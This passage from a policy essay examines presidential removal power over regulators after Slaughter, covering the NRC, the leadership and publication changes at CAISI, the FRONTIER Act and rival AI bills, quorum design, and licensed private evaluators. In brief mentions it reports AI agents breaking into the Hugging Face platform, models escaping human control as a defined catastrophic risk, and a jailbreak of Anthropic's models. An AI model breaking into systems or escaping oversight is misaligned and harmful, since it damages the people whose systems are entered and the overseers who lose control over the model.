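*Humphrey's Executor* was still the law when Trump dismissed Hanson. NOTUS reported that on the same day a federal judge ordered Trump to reinstate three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Hanson did not get his seat back, and a lawsuit like theirs would probably fail after *Slaughter*, since the NRC writes binding rules and issues licenses. Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026), in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*, reported that Justice Sotomayor named the NRC among the bodies likely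 to lose their independence. They also quoted Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School, who said the ruling did not expressly end removal protection at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees electricity and gas markets. The ruling did not expressly end it at the NRC either, so a fired commissioner could still sue.

Hanson's dismissal affected control of the NRC more than the FTC dismissals affected control of the FTC. When Trump took office, the NRC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He immediately made David Wright, a Republican, chair, but Republicans held both terms due to end in 2025 and 2026. Unless a Democrat resigned, Trump would have had to wait until the summer of 2027 to replace one. Dismissing Hanson let him fill a seat that a Democrat would otherwise have held for four more years.

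Trump did not get a majority quickly. Wright's term ended on June 30, before the Senate confirmed him for another, and by mid-July the commission was down to three members with no acting chair, according to Nuclear News' *NRC confronts "unprecedented position"* (2025). The Senate later returned Wright to the commission. It confirmed Ho Nieh in November, and Douglas Weaver took his seat in December. Trump made Nieh chair on January 8, 2026. The other two members, Bradley Crowell and Matthew Marzano, are Democrats confirmed during Biden's presidency. The commission is therefore full again and still satisfies the partisan-balance rule.

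### The case that the commission was too slow

On May 23, three weeks before he dismissed Hanson, Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on reforming the NRC. In it, he criticized the NRC for failing to approve commercial reactors in recent decades. The order directed the commission to streamline licensing and revise its regulations, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. It also required staff cuts but allowed the offices that license new reactors to grow, according to a highly critical article on Energy Central, an energy industry site. FedScoop reported that Trump also wanted the NRC to rely less on safety models based on the assumption that no dose of radiation is safe.

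Republicans in Congress had long blamed the NRC's strict and slow reviews for the shortage of new plants. Nieh, who has worked in the industry for 33 years, gave an example at the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Proposed Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). During his earlier time at the agency, reviewers of one reactor design became interested in a ventilation system that had no bearing on safety, and managers had to tell them to leave it alone. He said that such reviews had taken too long and cost too much. He added that investors will put their money elsewhere if they cannot predict when a regulator will decide.

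Democrats accepted much of this criticism. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, a bipartisan law signed by Biden, required the NRC to license reactors more efficiently and to rewrite its mission statement accordingly. The complaint about the old commission was therefore a real one, and elected politicians had already acted on it without dismissing anyone.

Licensing has since become much faster. The NRC gave TerraPower a construction permit for an advanced reactor in under 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. It was the first permit for a commercial reactor in nearly a decade. The NRC also renewed the license of the Robinson plant in South Carolina in less than a year, its fastest renewal ever. The renewal took roughly half the time and money that had been normal two years earlier.

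It is hard to credit Hanson's dismissal with any of this. At the hearing, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse quoted TerraPower's chief executive as saying that the regulator had been a worry "four or five plus years ago" but that progress had begun then. Hanson chaired the commission for most of those years, and he was still a member when the NRC published its new mission statement in January 2025. Software may have helped too. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reported that the NRC's chief data officer credited AI tools with shortening reviews. Crowell gave a less flattering explanation, saying that the staff had mostly been handling one application at a time and would struggle when several arrived together.

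The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body of engineers and scientists, had predicted the opposite effect, warning on the Monday after the dismissal that removing commissioners without cause creates uncertainty that could delay new reactors. The delay has not appeared so far. However, investors' fear of sudden policy changes would affect decisions about whether to apply at all, which take longer to observe than review times.

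### Votes, reviews and dissent at the NRC

The commissioners are now rewriting most of the rules they enforce. Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray counted 27 rulemakings under the executive order and changes to 71 guidance documents in a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September. The most disputed proposal would replace the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds. ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) described the requirement as a foundational principle that has limited Americans' exposure for fifty years. The proposal closely follows the President's stated wish to move away from models that assume no radiation dose is safe. However, scientists disagree about the effects of very low doses, and a commission could reach the same view without the President's prompting.

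The commissioners' decision-making has also changed. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to send significant rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs before publishing them. Nieh told the senators that the office had mostly commented on how the NRC explained the need for a rule and on costs and benefits, and had left the technical content largely intact. But the commissioners no longer vote in public on these rules, before or after the White House review. Nieh said that under government-wide procedure their votes are part of a confidential deliberation. Whitehouse disputed the legal basis for that, and Nieh agreed to give the committee a list of the votes.

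A temporary steering committee oversees the rewriting. Two of its three members are the NRC's top manager and its general counsel, and the third is on loan from outside the agency. No commissioner attends the meetings. Whitehouse suspected a "shadow commission" that answered to the White House or the Energy Department. Nieh replied that the committee only manages the project and that commissioners can reject whatever it recommends. Both descriptions could be partly accurate, since people who choose which options reach the commissioners have some influence over the vote.

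Crowell gave the most direct testimony about removal. He told the senators that commissioners now have to think twice before they speak "for fear of being fired", and that the staff notice. He said this in public, minutes after criticizing the executive order's deadlines, so the fear had not silenced him. Marzano also objected, warning that schedule pressure might start to determine outcomes. He had also used a vote to question a plan that would let plant operators run the mock attacks that test their own security. A 2005 law requires those exercises to be free of any conflict of interest. Neither man's testimony can show how many objections commissioners have kept to themselves.

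If Trump had respected the removal clause, the Democrats could have kept a majority until 2027 and would have had less reason for caution. They would probably still have approved much of the program, since Crowell helped write the new mission statement and said the executive order builds on reforms already under way. The clause would more likely have made a difference in contested cases, such as the radiation rule and the security exercises. FERC set a precedent during Trump's first term, when it resisted his efforts to favor coal in energy markets. Clark and colleagues quoted Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor, who recalled this resistance and strongly doubted that FERC would repeat it.

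A protected majority might also have insisted on publishing its votes, or refused to let a steering committee run the rulemakings without a commissioner present. Removal protection can therefore help against pressure that doesn't involve dismissal, if the protected officials have some power to refuse. They still would not have controlled the agency's budget. The White House's proposed 2027 budget would cut the NRC's appropriation by 8.1 percent and its inspector general's by 24.2 percent, according to FedScoop. The inspector general is the official best placed to investigate whether outsiders have interfered with the staff.

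Protecting commissioners from removal does not keep engineers from leaving, either. Crowell said the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59. The Government Accountability Office's 2026 audit for Congress, *Nuclear Power*, found a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. Politics explains only some of this. Nuclear companies are hiring and can pay more, and Nieh said people also left over long commutes and limited telework. The audit also found that the NRC had barely used the hiring and pay powers Congress gave it in 2024. In two years it had awarded $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people, and it had not used its new authority over direct hiring or salaries.

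### CAISI's three leaders in 2026

The Commerce Department created CAISI in November 2023, at Biden's direction, as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. He said that national security had been used as a pretext for regulation and that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). He still expected CAISI to evaluate commercial AI systems. For-cause protection for the director would not have prevented the change of name or emphasis, because a department that sets up an office on its own authority can redirect it in the same way. Only a statute that fixed the office's duties would have constrained Lutnick.

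In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon over the military use of its models. The government technology publication MeriTalk cited the Washington Post's account that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized where he had worked.

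The Commerce Department gave a milder account. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Mitchell's sources said Burns was still onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

The two accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job, and that could decide the case under a removal clause. If he held the post, his past work for Anthropic would not count as inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. It would also be a weak "cause" under *Cook*, since nobody has alleged any misconduct. Having someone from Anthropic judge its models and those of its competitors was a legitimate concern, but the department could have kept him out of those evaluations, and his career was public knowledge when it picked him. If Burns had not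 yet taken office, a removal clause would not have protected him. The charter of an AI testing body should therefore say exactly when an appointment takes effect.

Removal protection might also have kept Burns from being chosen, through the seesaw effect that Ioannidou and colleagues described at central banks. If the White House had known it could not easily dismiss CAISI's director, it would have had good reason to check each candidate's history more carefully before choosing one.

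Fall led CAISI for three months. In July the Commerce Department confirmed that he was resigning, and Axios' *Scoop* quoted an official who said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, on June 30, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in early November CAISI still had none.

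No removal rule stops an official from resigning. If Commerce's explanation is right, the protection Fall lacked was a fixed term. A vacancy can also undo protection where it exists, because an acting head usually has another job and another boss, and can lose the acting role as soon as someone else fills it. A legislature could limit how long an acting director may serve, or let a named deputy with the same protection take over automatically.

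### The halt in publications

CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1, 2026. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order on AI and security that directs the Treasury Secretary, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the instruction as a pause on public reports while the government put the order into effect.

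One objection came from Ted Budd, a North Carolina senator from the President's own Republican Party, in a June 26 letter to two senior White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's part in the work but argued that published findings help outside researchers. He also pointed out that CAISI had used its reports to warn American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

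A detailed account of how a model breaks into computer systems could help someone do the same, which is a reason to keep some results secret. But it hardly explains a halt to all reports, because a tester can withhold the method and still publish the score, or say only whether a model passed.

Fall was in charge when the reported order came, and carrying it out did not require dismissing him. For-cause protection would have let him protest more freely, but he still could not have published classified material, and refusing a lawful instruction from his superiors might have counted as neglect of duty. The department also controls the website. A legal duty to publish would have helped him more, especially one that set a deadline and required a written explanation for anything left out.

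The NRC must publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. Kaptur and Murray could challenge the radiation proposal in detail because the NRC had published it in July, even though the commissioners' votes were secret. They could also ask for staff members' written dissents, since the NRC has formal programs for recording them. CAISI has no equivalent duty to publish, so when its reports stopped, outsiders could not tell which models it had tested or whether anyone had disagreed with the findings.

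### Reporting to the White House

CAISI lost influence in other ways during the summer. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a program for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. The Commerce Department took part, but NDTV noted that the White House had left CAISI out. CAISI was then renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after "super intelligence," the administration's preferred term for AI.

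*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News on November 8, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two unnamed former government officials with knowledge of the discussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. Critics feared that political staff would alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

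The optimists have a point about funding, because even an independent tester will miss things if it cannot afford enough staff and computing power. But the same arrangement would let the White House see an unwelcome result before the public does, and CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations. These two changes are worse together than either would be alone, because if CAISI still released evaluations on a schedule, outsiders would have some chance of noticing that one was late or oddly worded.

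A director with for-cause protection could have declined the informal request and asked for a written order. In November CAISI had only an acting director, and staff several levels below the Commerce Secretary could not easily refuse on their own. Several members of Congress want to establish CAISI by statute. They could add a modest requirement that CAISI record every contact with the White House about an evaluation and disclose the record to Congress, since an informal request produces no document that a court could review or a congressional committee could demand.

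## Proposals for a federal AI regulator after Slaughter

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) published a one-page framework for regulating AI. They called for an "independent oversight body" to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. The body would audit applicants and study AI's effects on the economy. To keep their licenses, companies would have to test their models and report harmful incidents.

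The framework did not specify who would lead this body or who could dismiss its leaders. At the time, the obvious design was a commission like the FTC. *Slaughter* rules out protected commissioners for a body with these powers, because refusing a license or auditing an unwilling company would almost certainly count as executive power. Only the economic studies might fall outside executive power, and probably only if Congress gave them to a separate body.

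Blumenthal and Hawley had moved away from an independent body before the ruling. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would make developers above a computing threshold submit their models for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The program would be part of the Energy Department, whose secretary serves at will.

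### The FRONTIER Act

Less than four weeks after *Slaughter*, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. It had five original cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and divides authority over them between two Commerce Department officials.

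One bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in a single line of its definitions. The Under Secretary would write minimum standards for companies' safety plans, receive reports of serious incidents, and license the private evaluators that the largest developers must hire. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need. The line that creates the office sets no term and no grounds for removal. Under the older cases, the power to appoint normally includes the power to dismiss, so the Secretary could fire the Under Secretary at any time, and the President could likewise fire the Secretary.

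A for-cause removal clause would probably not help, because an official who writes binding rules for a whole industry has too much authority over policy to fit the old exception for inferior officers.

The Commerce Secretary alone could suspend a model. If a frontier model appears to pose an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can issue a provisional order that suspends its development, release or use inside the company. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent. It then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold one and rule. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To extend the suspension, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding.

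Courts could not review the suspension until the final order, except on constitutional claims. A company might therefore lose 45 days of sales before a judge looked at the evidence. The federal district court in Washington could then overturn the final order if it was unreasonable or unlawful, but the order would normally stay in force during the lawsuit. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

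According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, no federal actor could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way. The bill names the President among those it binds, so he could not lawfully halt a model by his own decree. But he could tell the Secretary to do it and replace a Secretary who refused.

Nearly all of these safeguards apply when the government wants to stop a model, so they do much less when it fails to stop one that it should. A licensed evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the emergency provisions do not require the Secretary to answer the referral or explain a refusal. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before making a finding but can ignore the advice, and doesn't have to consult anyone if no finding is begun. An Under Secretary who pressed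 for a suspension could therefore be overruled and then fired without the public learning of either.

### How the other proposals compare

Obernolte and Trahan had released a much broader discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), on June 2. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden some state AI laws for three years. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it would also have written CAISI into law and had the Commerce Secretary appoint its director.

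The director would have had no more job security than the Under Secretary but far more resources. The draft authorized $100 million a year for three years, about ten times CAISI's current budget, and let the center pay technical experts above the usual federal scale. The July bill does not mention CAISI and gives the Under Secretary no budget, no special hiring powers and only a narrow right to charge fees. For an office that must write three sets of rules within 180 days, this lack of resources is probably a bigger weakness than the missing removal clause.

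The July bill also dropped the draft's whistleblower protections. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* pointed out that employees of AI companies could still report dangers to the Under Secretary through a confidential channel, but that nothing in the bill would stop their employers from firing them for it.

On June 25, the House Science Committee separately advanced an Obernolte bill that would establish CAISI in statute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The text published by the House Science Committee (2026) gives the Commerce Secretary three months to appoint a director with suitable experience. Its subsection on the director sets no term and no grounds for removal, so the bill would have made Chris Fall's office more secure without giving him any more protection from removal.

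In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that under the draft, the government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary acts first and a judge reviews the order later.

Federal judges have life tenure, so this requirement partly replaces removal protection. A president who wanted to punish a company by suspending its model would have to convince a judge he could not fire. But the requirement does not help if the president never asks the court to act, and even a week-long hearing could be too slow if a company was about to publish a model's weights. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might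 make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it admitted was not precise enough.

House members returned to the subject on November 19, when Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, outlined the SAFE AI Act. It would include civil penalties, outside checks on companies' work and "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The members presented it as a minimum that states could build on. They then released a full discussion draft, which Targeted News Service carried on December 2.

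The same week, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both proposals with a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a new regulator with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. All three would also place the regulator in the Commerce Department, in the part of government where the President's control is least in doubt.

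Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In mid-September, Trahan and Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). A day later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

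### Senate confirmation, party balance and supermajorities

Congress can still make an AI regulator harder to control without limiting dismissal. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can require Senate confirmation even for inferior officers, so lawmakers could add that requirement for the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary. Senators could then reject an unqualified nominee or ask a nominee to promise publicly to publish test results.

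A disputed confirmation could use up most of the 180 days in which the Under Secretary's rules are due. Confirmation also gives the official no job security, because the President can dismiss them the day after the Senate confirms them. The President can then leave the post empty and have an acting official do the work. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act generally allows this for 210 days, and for longer while a nomination is pending. But the act does not let a president install acting members on the multimember boards that run independent agencies, which is a good reason to prefer a board to a single head.

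A board can also have a party limit, such as the FTC's maximum of three seats per party, which leaves room for dissenters from outside the President's party. But presidents and Senate leaders will then look for reliable partisans, while many of the best AI engineers have no party connections. A president can get around the limit by leaving the other seats empty, as Trump did at the FTC, or by appointing an independent who agrees with him. A president might also argue in court that a party limit unlawfully restricts whom he may appoint, using the same reasoning that ended the limits on whom he may dismiss.

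Requiring four votes out of five would give the minority real power, but it would also let two members keep a dangerous model on the market. Congress could avoid this by requiring three votes to suspend a model and four to lift the suspension. A president could respond by dismissing whoever withheld the fourth vote. Whether that worked would depend on how many members the board needed to act.

### A five-member board with a quorum of four

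Suppose Congress gave the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers to a five-member board with a quorum of four, instead of to the Commerce Secretary. A new president inherits a board split three to two against him. On March 1 the board serves a provisional order suspending a model that the President wants released. On March 11 he dismisses two of his three opponents, leaving two allies and one opponent.

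With a quorum of three, the remaining members could lift the order that afternoon by two votes to one, but a quorum of four prevents them from voting at all. The President may not need a vote, however, because a provisional order lapses after 45 days unless the board replaces it with a final one, which it cannot do without a quorum. The suspension therefore ends on April 15, so the higher quorum delays its end by only 35 days.

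Congress could prevent this by providing that an existing order stays in force until the board votes to lift it.

| Rule in the statute | What happens to the suspension after March 11 |
|---|---|
| Quorum of three, simple majority | The two allies can lift it immediately |
| Quorum of four, orders lapse after 45 days | It ends on April 15 without a vote |
| Quorum of four, orders stay in force, simple majority | It continues until the Senate confirms a fourth member |
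| Quorum of four, orders stay in force, four votes to lift | It continues until the Senate confirms a fourth member and all four agree |

Under the last two rules, the President needs the Senate to confirm a new ally. That would give him three votes against one, which is enough for a simple majority. If lifting the order takes four votes, the remaining opponent can still block it. If the President dismisses that opponent too, the board falls below its quorum again, and he needs another confirmation.

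The drawback is that the company's model stays blocked for as long as the White House and the Senate disagree, even if the board was wrong about it. A court could be given power to lift the order if new evidence showed that the danger had passed. Otherwise, a hostile Senate could keep a harmless model off the market by refusing to confirm anyone.

A quorum requirement is more useful against a president who wants the board to act than against one who wants no regulation. If a president dismissed two members so that the rest would suspend a critic's model, the remaining members would lack the quorum to issue the order. But a president who wanted no regulation could shut the board down by dismissing two members. The effect on companies would depend on the type of law. Under a law like the MONITOR Act, which requires approval before release, a paralyzed board would hold up every new model, and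 companies would press the President to fill the seats. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies could release models unless someone stopped them, so paralysis would suit them.

Boards have also tried to keep working without a quorum. In late 2007 the National Labor Relations Board was about to lose most of its members, so it delegated its powers to a group of three. One of them soon left, and the other two issued nearly 600 decisions before the Supreme Court ruled in *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010) that they had no authority to act for the board. An AI statute should bar members and staff from exercising the board's main powers while it lacks a quorum. It might make an exception for a short emergency suspension, since the board may lack a quorum when a dangerous model appears.

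### Publication and procedure

Mandatory publication makes a policy change after a dismissal easier to see, though it doesn't keep an official in office. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. Congress would get a copy of every order, including provisional ones, within three days. If an order lapsed, the Secretary would have to explain why to congressional committees within seven days, but not to the public. A president who wanted to end a suspension quietly could therefore have the Secretary wait up to 90 days for the order to lapse instead of lifting it.

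Because published details can also help attackers, the bill lets the Secretary remove passages to protect national security, public safety or trade secrets, provided the published version describes and justifies the cuts. The Secretary could use the same exception to hide an embarrassing finding. CAISI's halted reports suggest a more basic problem: officials can avoid publishing a conclusion by never formally reaching one. Congress could tie the duty to publish to an event that officials don't control. For example, it could require the Secretary, within ten days of an evaluator referring an imminent risk, to publish either an order or the reasons for not issuing one, with the Under Secretary's written advice attached.

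The bill already sends information to some officials whom the President can't dismiss. State attorneys general who sign up would receive evaluators' reports, including any warning of an imminent catastrophic risk. They could not suspend a model, but they could sue for up to $1 million a day if a developer broke the evaluation rules. A suit by the federal Attorney General over the same violations would block a new state suit or put an existing one on hold. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore sue it and then proceed slowly.

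Other procedural duties make officials explain themselves before they act. The Under Secretary would have to publish proposed rules and consider public comments, and a court could strike down a rule that ignored the evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural requirements of this kind. If the Secretary dismissed the Under Secretary, these requirements would bind the successor too. But they slow a regulator's response to new dangers, and presidents can often avoid them by issuing informal guidance, claiming an emergency, or leaving a rule in place without enforcing it.

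The FRONTIER Act's requirement for a technical assessment would be especially easy to avoid. Before finding an imminent risk, the Secretary must prepare an assessment using the department's published methods, but only if it has published relevant ones. A Secretary could therefore skip the assessment by never publishing any methods. Congress could close this gap by setting a deadline for publishing the methods and letting a company challenge any final order issued without them.

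### Narrower powers

Congress can also limit the discretion of whoever replaces a dismissed official. The FRONTIER Act does this through its definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve specific kinds of conduct, such as helping to make a weapon or escaping human control. A Secretary could not plausibly use this definition to suspend a chatbot for its political answers.

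Elsewhere the bill is much broader. It requires evaluators to judge whether a developer has reduced a model's risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. People who agree on every test result could still disagree about that, and the Under Secretary can revoke an evaluator's license over the answer. This is close to the kind of choice Tucker would leave to politicians, and Gorsuch might well say that Congress has to make it. Lawmakers could instead name particular tests and passing scores, which would leave a new Under Secretary less room to change the outcome. But advances in AI would soon make the tests outdated, and Congress would have to keep replacing them.

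The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which would exempt more models, but not lower it. This narrow power favors deregulation. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, the office could not cover them without a new law. A White House that wanted lighter regulation would only need an Under Secretary willing to raise the threshold. Letting the office move the threshold in both directions, within limits set by Congress, would give it more discretion but make it harder to use that discretion only for deregulation.

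A president can have officials enforce even a precise statute less, and courts rarely review a decision not to enforce. Congress would have more leverage if the regulator's powers expired after a few years, because a president can veto a bill that removes powers but not an expiration date already in the law. To keep the powers, he would have to persuade Congress to renew them, and members could ask how his appointees had treated the testers. The danger is that a president who never wanted the regulator would willingly let its powers expire.

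## Licensed private evaluators as a substitute for removal protection

None of the main AI bills introduced since *Slaughter* protects the regulator's head from dismissal. Some lawyers and advocates would therefore have private organizations test AI developers under a government license, and leave officials to decide what to do about the results. The President cannot fire a private company's staff, so the testers would have a kind of job security that Congress can no longer give the head of a regulatory agency.

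### How the licensing would work

The most detailed version of licensed private evaluation is in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would apply to developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

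To get a license, an organization submits a plan that describes its tests, how it will keep them current and who will run them. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. The bill leaves the details of the conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary, but those rules must require IVOs to disclose their funding and to audit the independence of their own staff and leaders.

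The developer chooses its IVO and would presumably pay it, since the bill provides no other funding. The bill is stricter about a separate annual audit, which checks whether a company follows its own safety plan. Neither the company nor that auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The bill does not apply these terms to IVOs, so the Under Secretary would have to add them by rule.

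Once hired, the IVO can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, it must report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot hold back a bad report. The developer has 14 days to respond to any recommended fixes, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

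The Under Secretary must revoke the license of an IVO that misled the government about its plan, seriously departed from it, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. An IVO also loses its license if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives an IVO a reason to report problems even when the client pays well. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill protects IVOs from nearly all claims over catastrophic harm unless victims prove that the IVO's willful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

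Illinois has enacted a simpler requirement. It became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditors check whether companies comply with their own safety standards, so a company with undemanding standards could pass easily. New York dropped a similar requirement after months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business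 and Human Rights, 2026).

Connecticut is trying a voluntary version. Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* reported that the state will accredit auditors for a four-year pilot and let companies earn seals of approval. According to an official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), written before final passage, the bill would allow the consumer protection department to approve up to five organizations. Because the program is voluntary, the companies that most need testing can stay out.

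### Separating facts from political choices

Supporters of private evaluation used to argue mainly that private organizations can pay scarce engineers more than the government does and change their methods faster. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (2026) that the Supreme Court has added a stronger reason: officials can direct an agency's work every day, but they would influence a private evaluator only occasionally, when they grant or review its license. A long contract that officials could end only through a formal process would insulate the evaluator further.

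Wilf-Townsend also expected private evaluators to help the public judge the government's claims about a model, which often rest on secret or highly technical evidence, whether an administration was too harsh on a company or too generous. He warned that if a few AI companies become national champions, officials will be tempted to do them favors. He did not want evaluators to be completely independent, because the public needs some control over such an important industry. He conceded that a badly designed private system could easily be worse than a well-designed public agency.

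Andrew Freedman made a bolder argument in the week of the ruling, in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*. He divided AI governance into measuring how dangerous models are and deciding what to do about it. He would leave the decisions to elected politicians and keep the measurements as far from them as possible. In his plan, competing IVOs would report to CAISI, and Congress, the states and the public could all act on the same findings. He thought removal protection had never achieved much, because commissioners still had good reasons to please the President.

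Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, so he has a stake in its success. Fathom says it takes no donations from corporations, including AI companies.

His distinction between facts and choices is sensible, but the FRONTIER Act blurs it by having IVOs weigh a model's benefits against its risks. His complaint about commissioners also applies to IVOs, since an evaluator has a reason to please its client if it wants another contract, and the Under Secretary if it wants to keep its license. His plan is also weak in its reliance on CAISI, which has stopped publishing its reviews. If IVOs reported only to CAISI, people outside the government might never see their findings. The FRONTIER Act handles this better by making developers publish the reports.

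### The government's actions against Anthropic

Wilf-Townsend's main evidence for political insulation was the government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026. In late February the company refused certain Pentagon contract terms. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government would not accept restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign entities, and announced that companies working with the military could not do business with Anthropic. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

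A federal court had blocked these moves when Wilf-Townsend wrote in July, but the legal position is now less clear. An appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one. In August, a California court had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

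In mid-June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access for foreign nationals anywhere in the world. In practice, Anthropic had to shut off the models for everyone. The company said the order contained no detailed explanation of the security concern. According to a reader's comment under Freedman's essay, which is weak evidence, the department acted on one reported jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), the administration accused Anthropic of refusing a safety request, and Anthropic called the flaws minor and already known.

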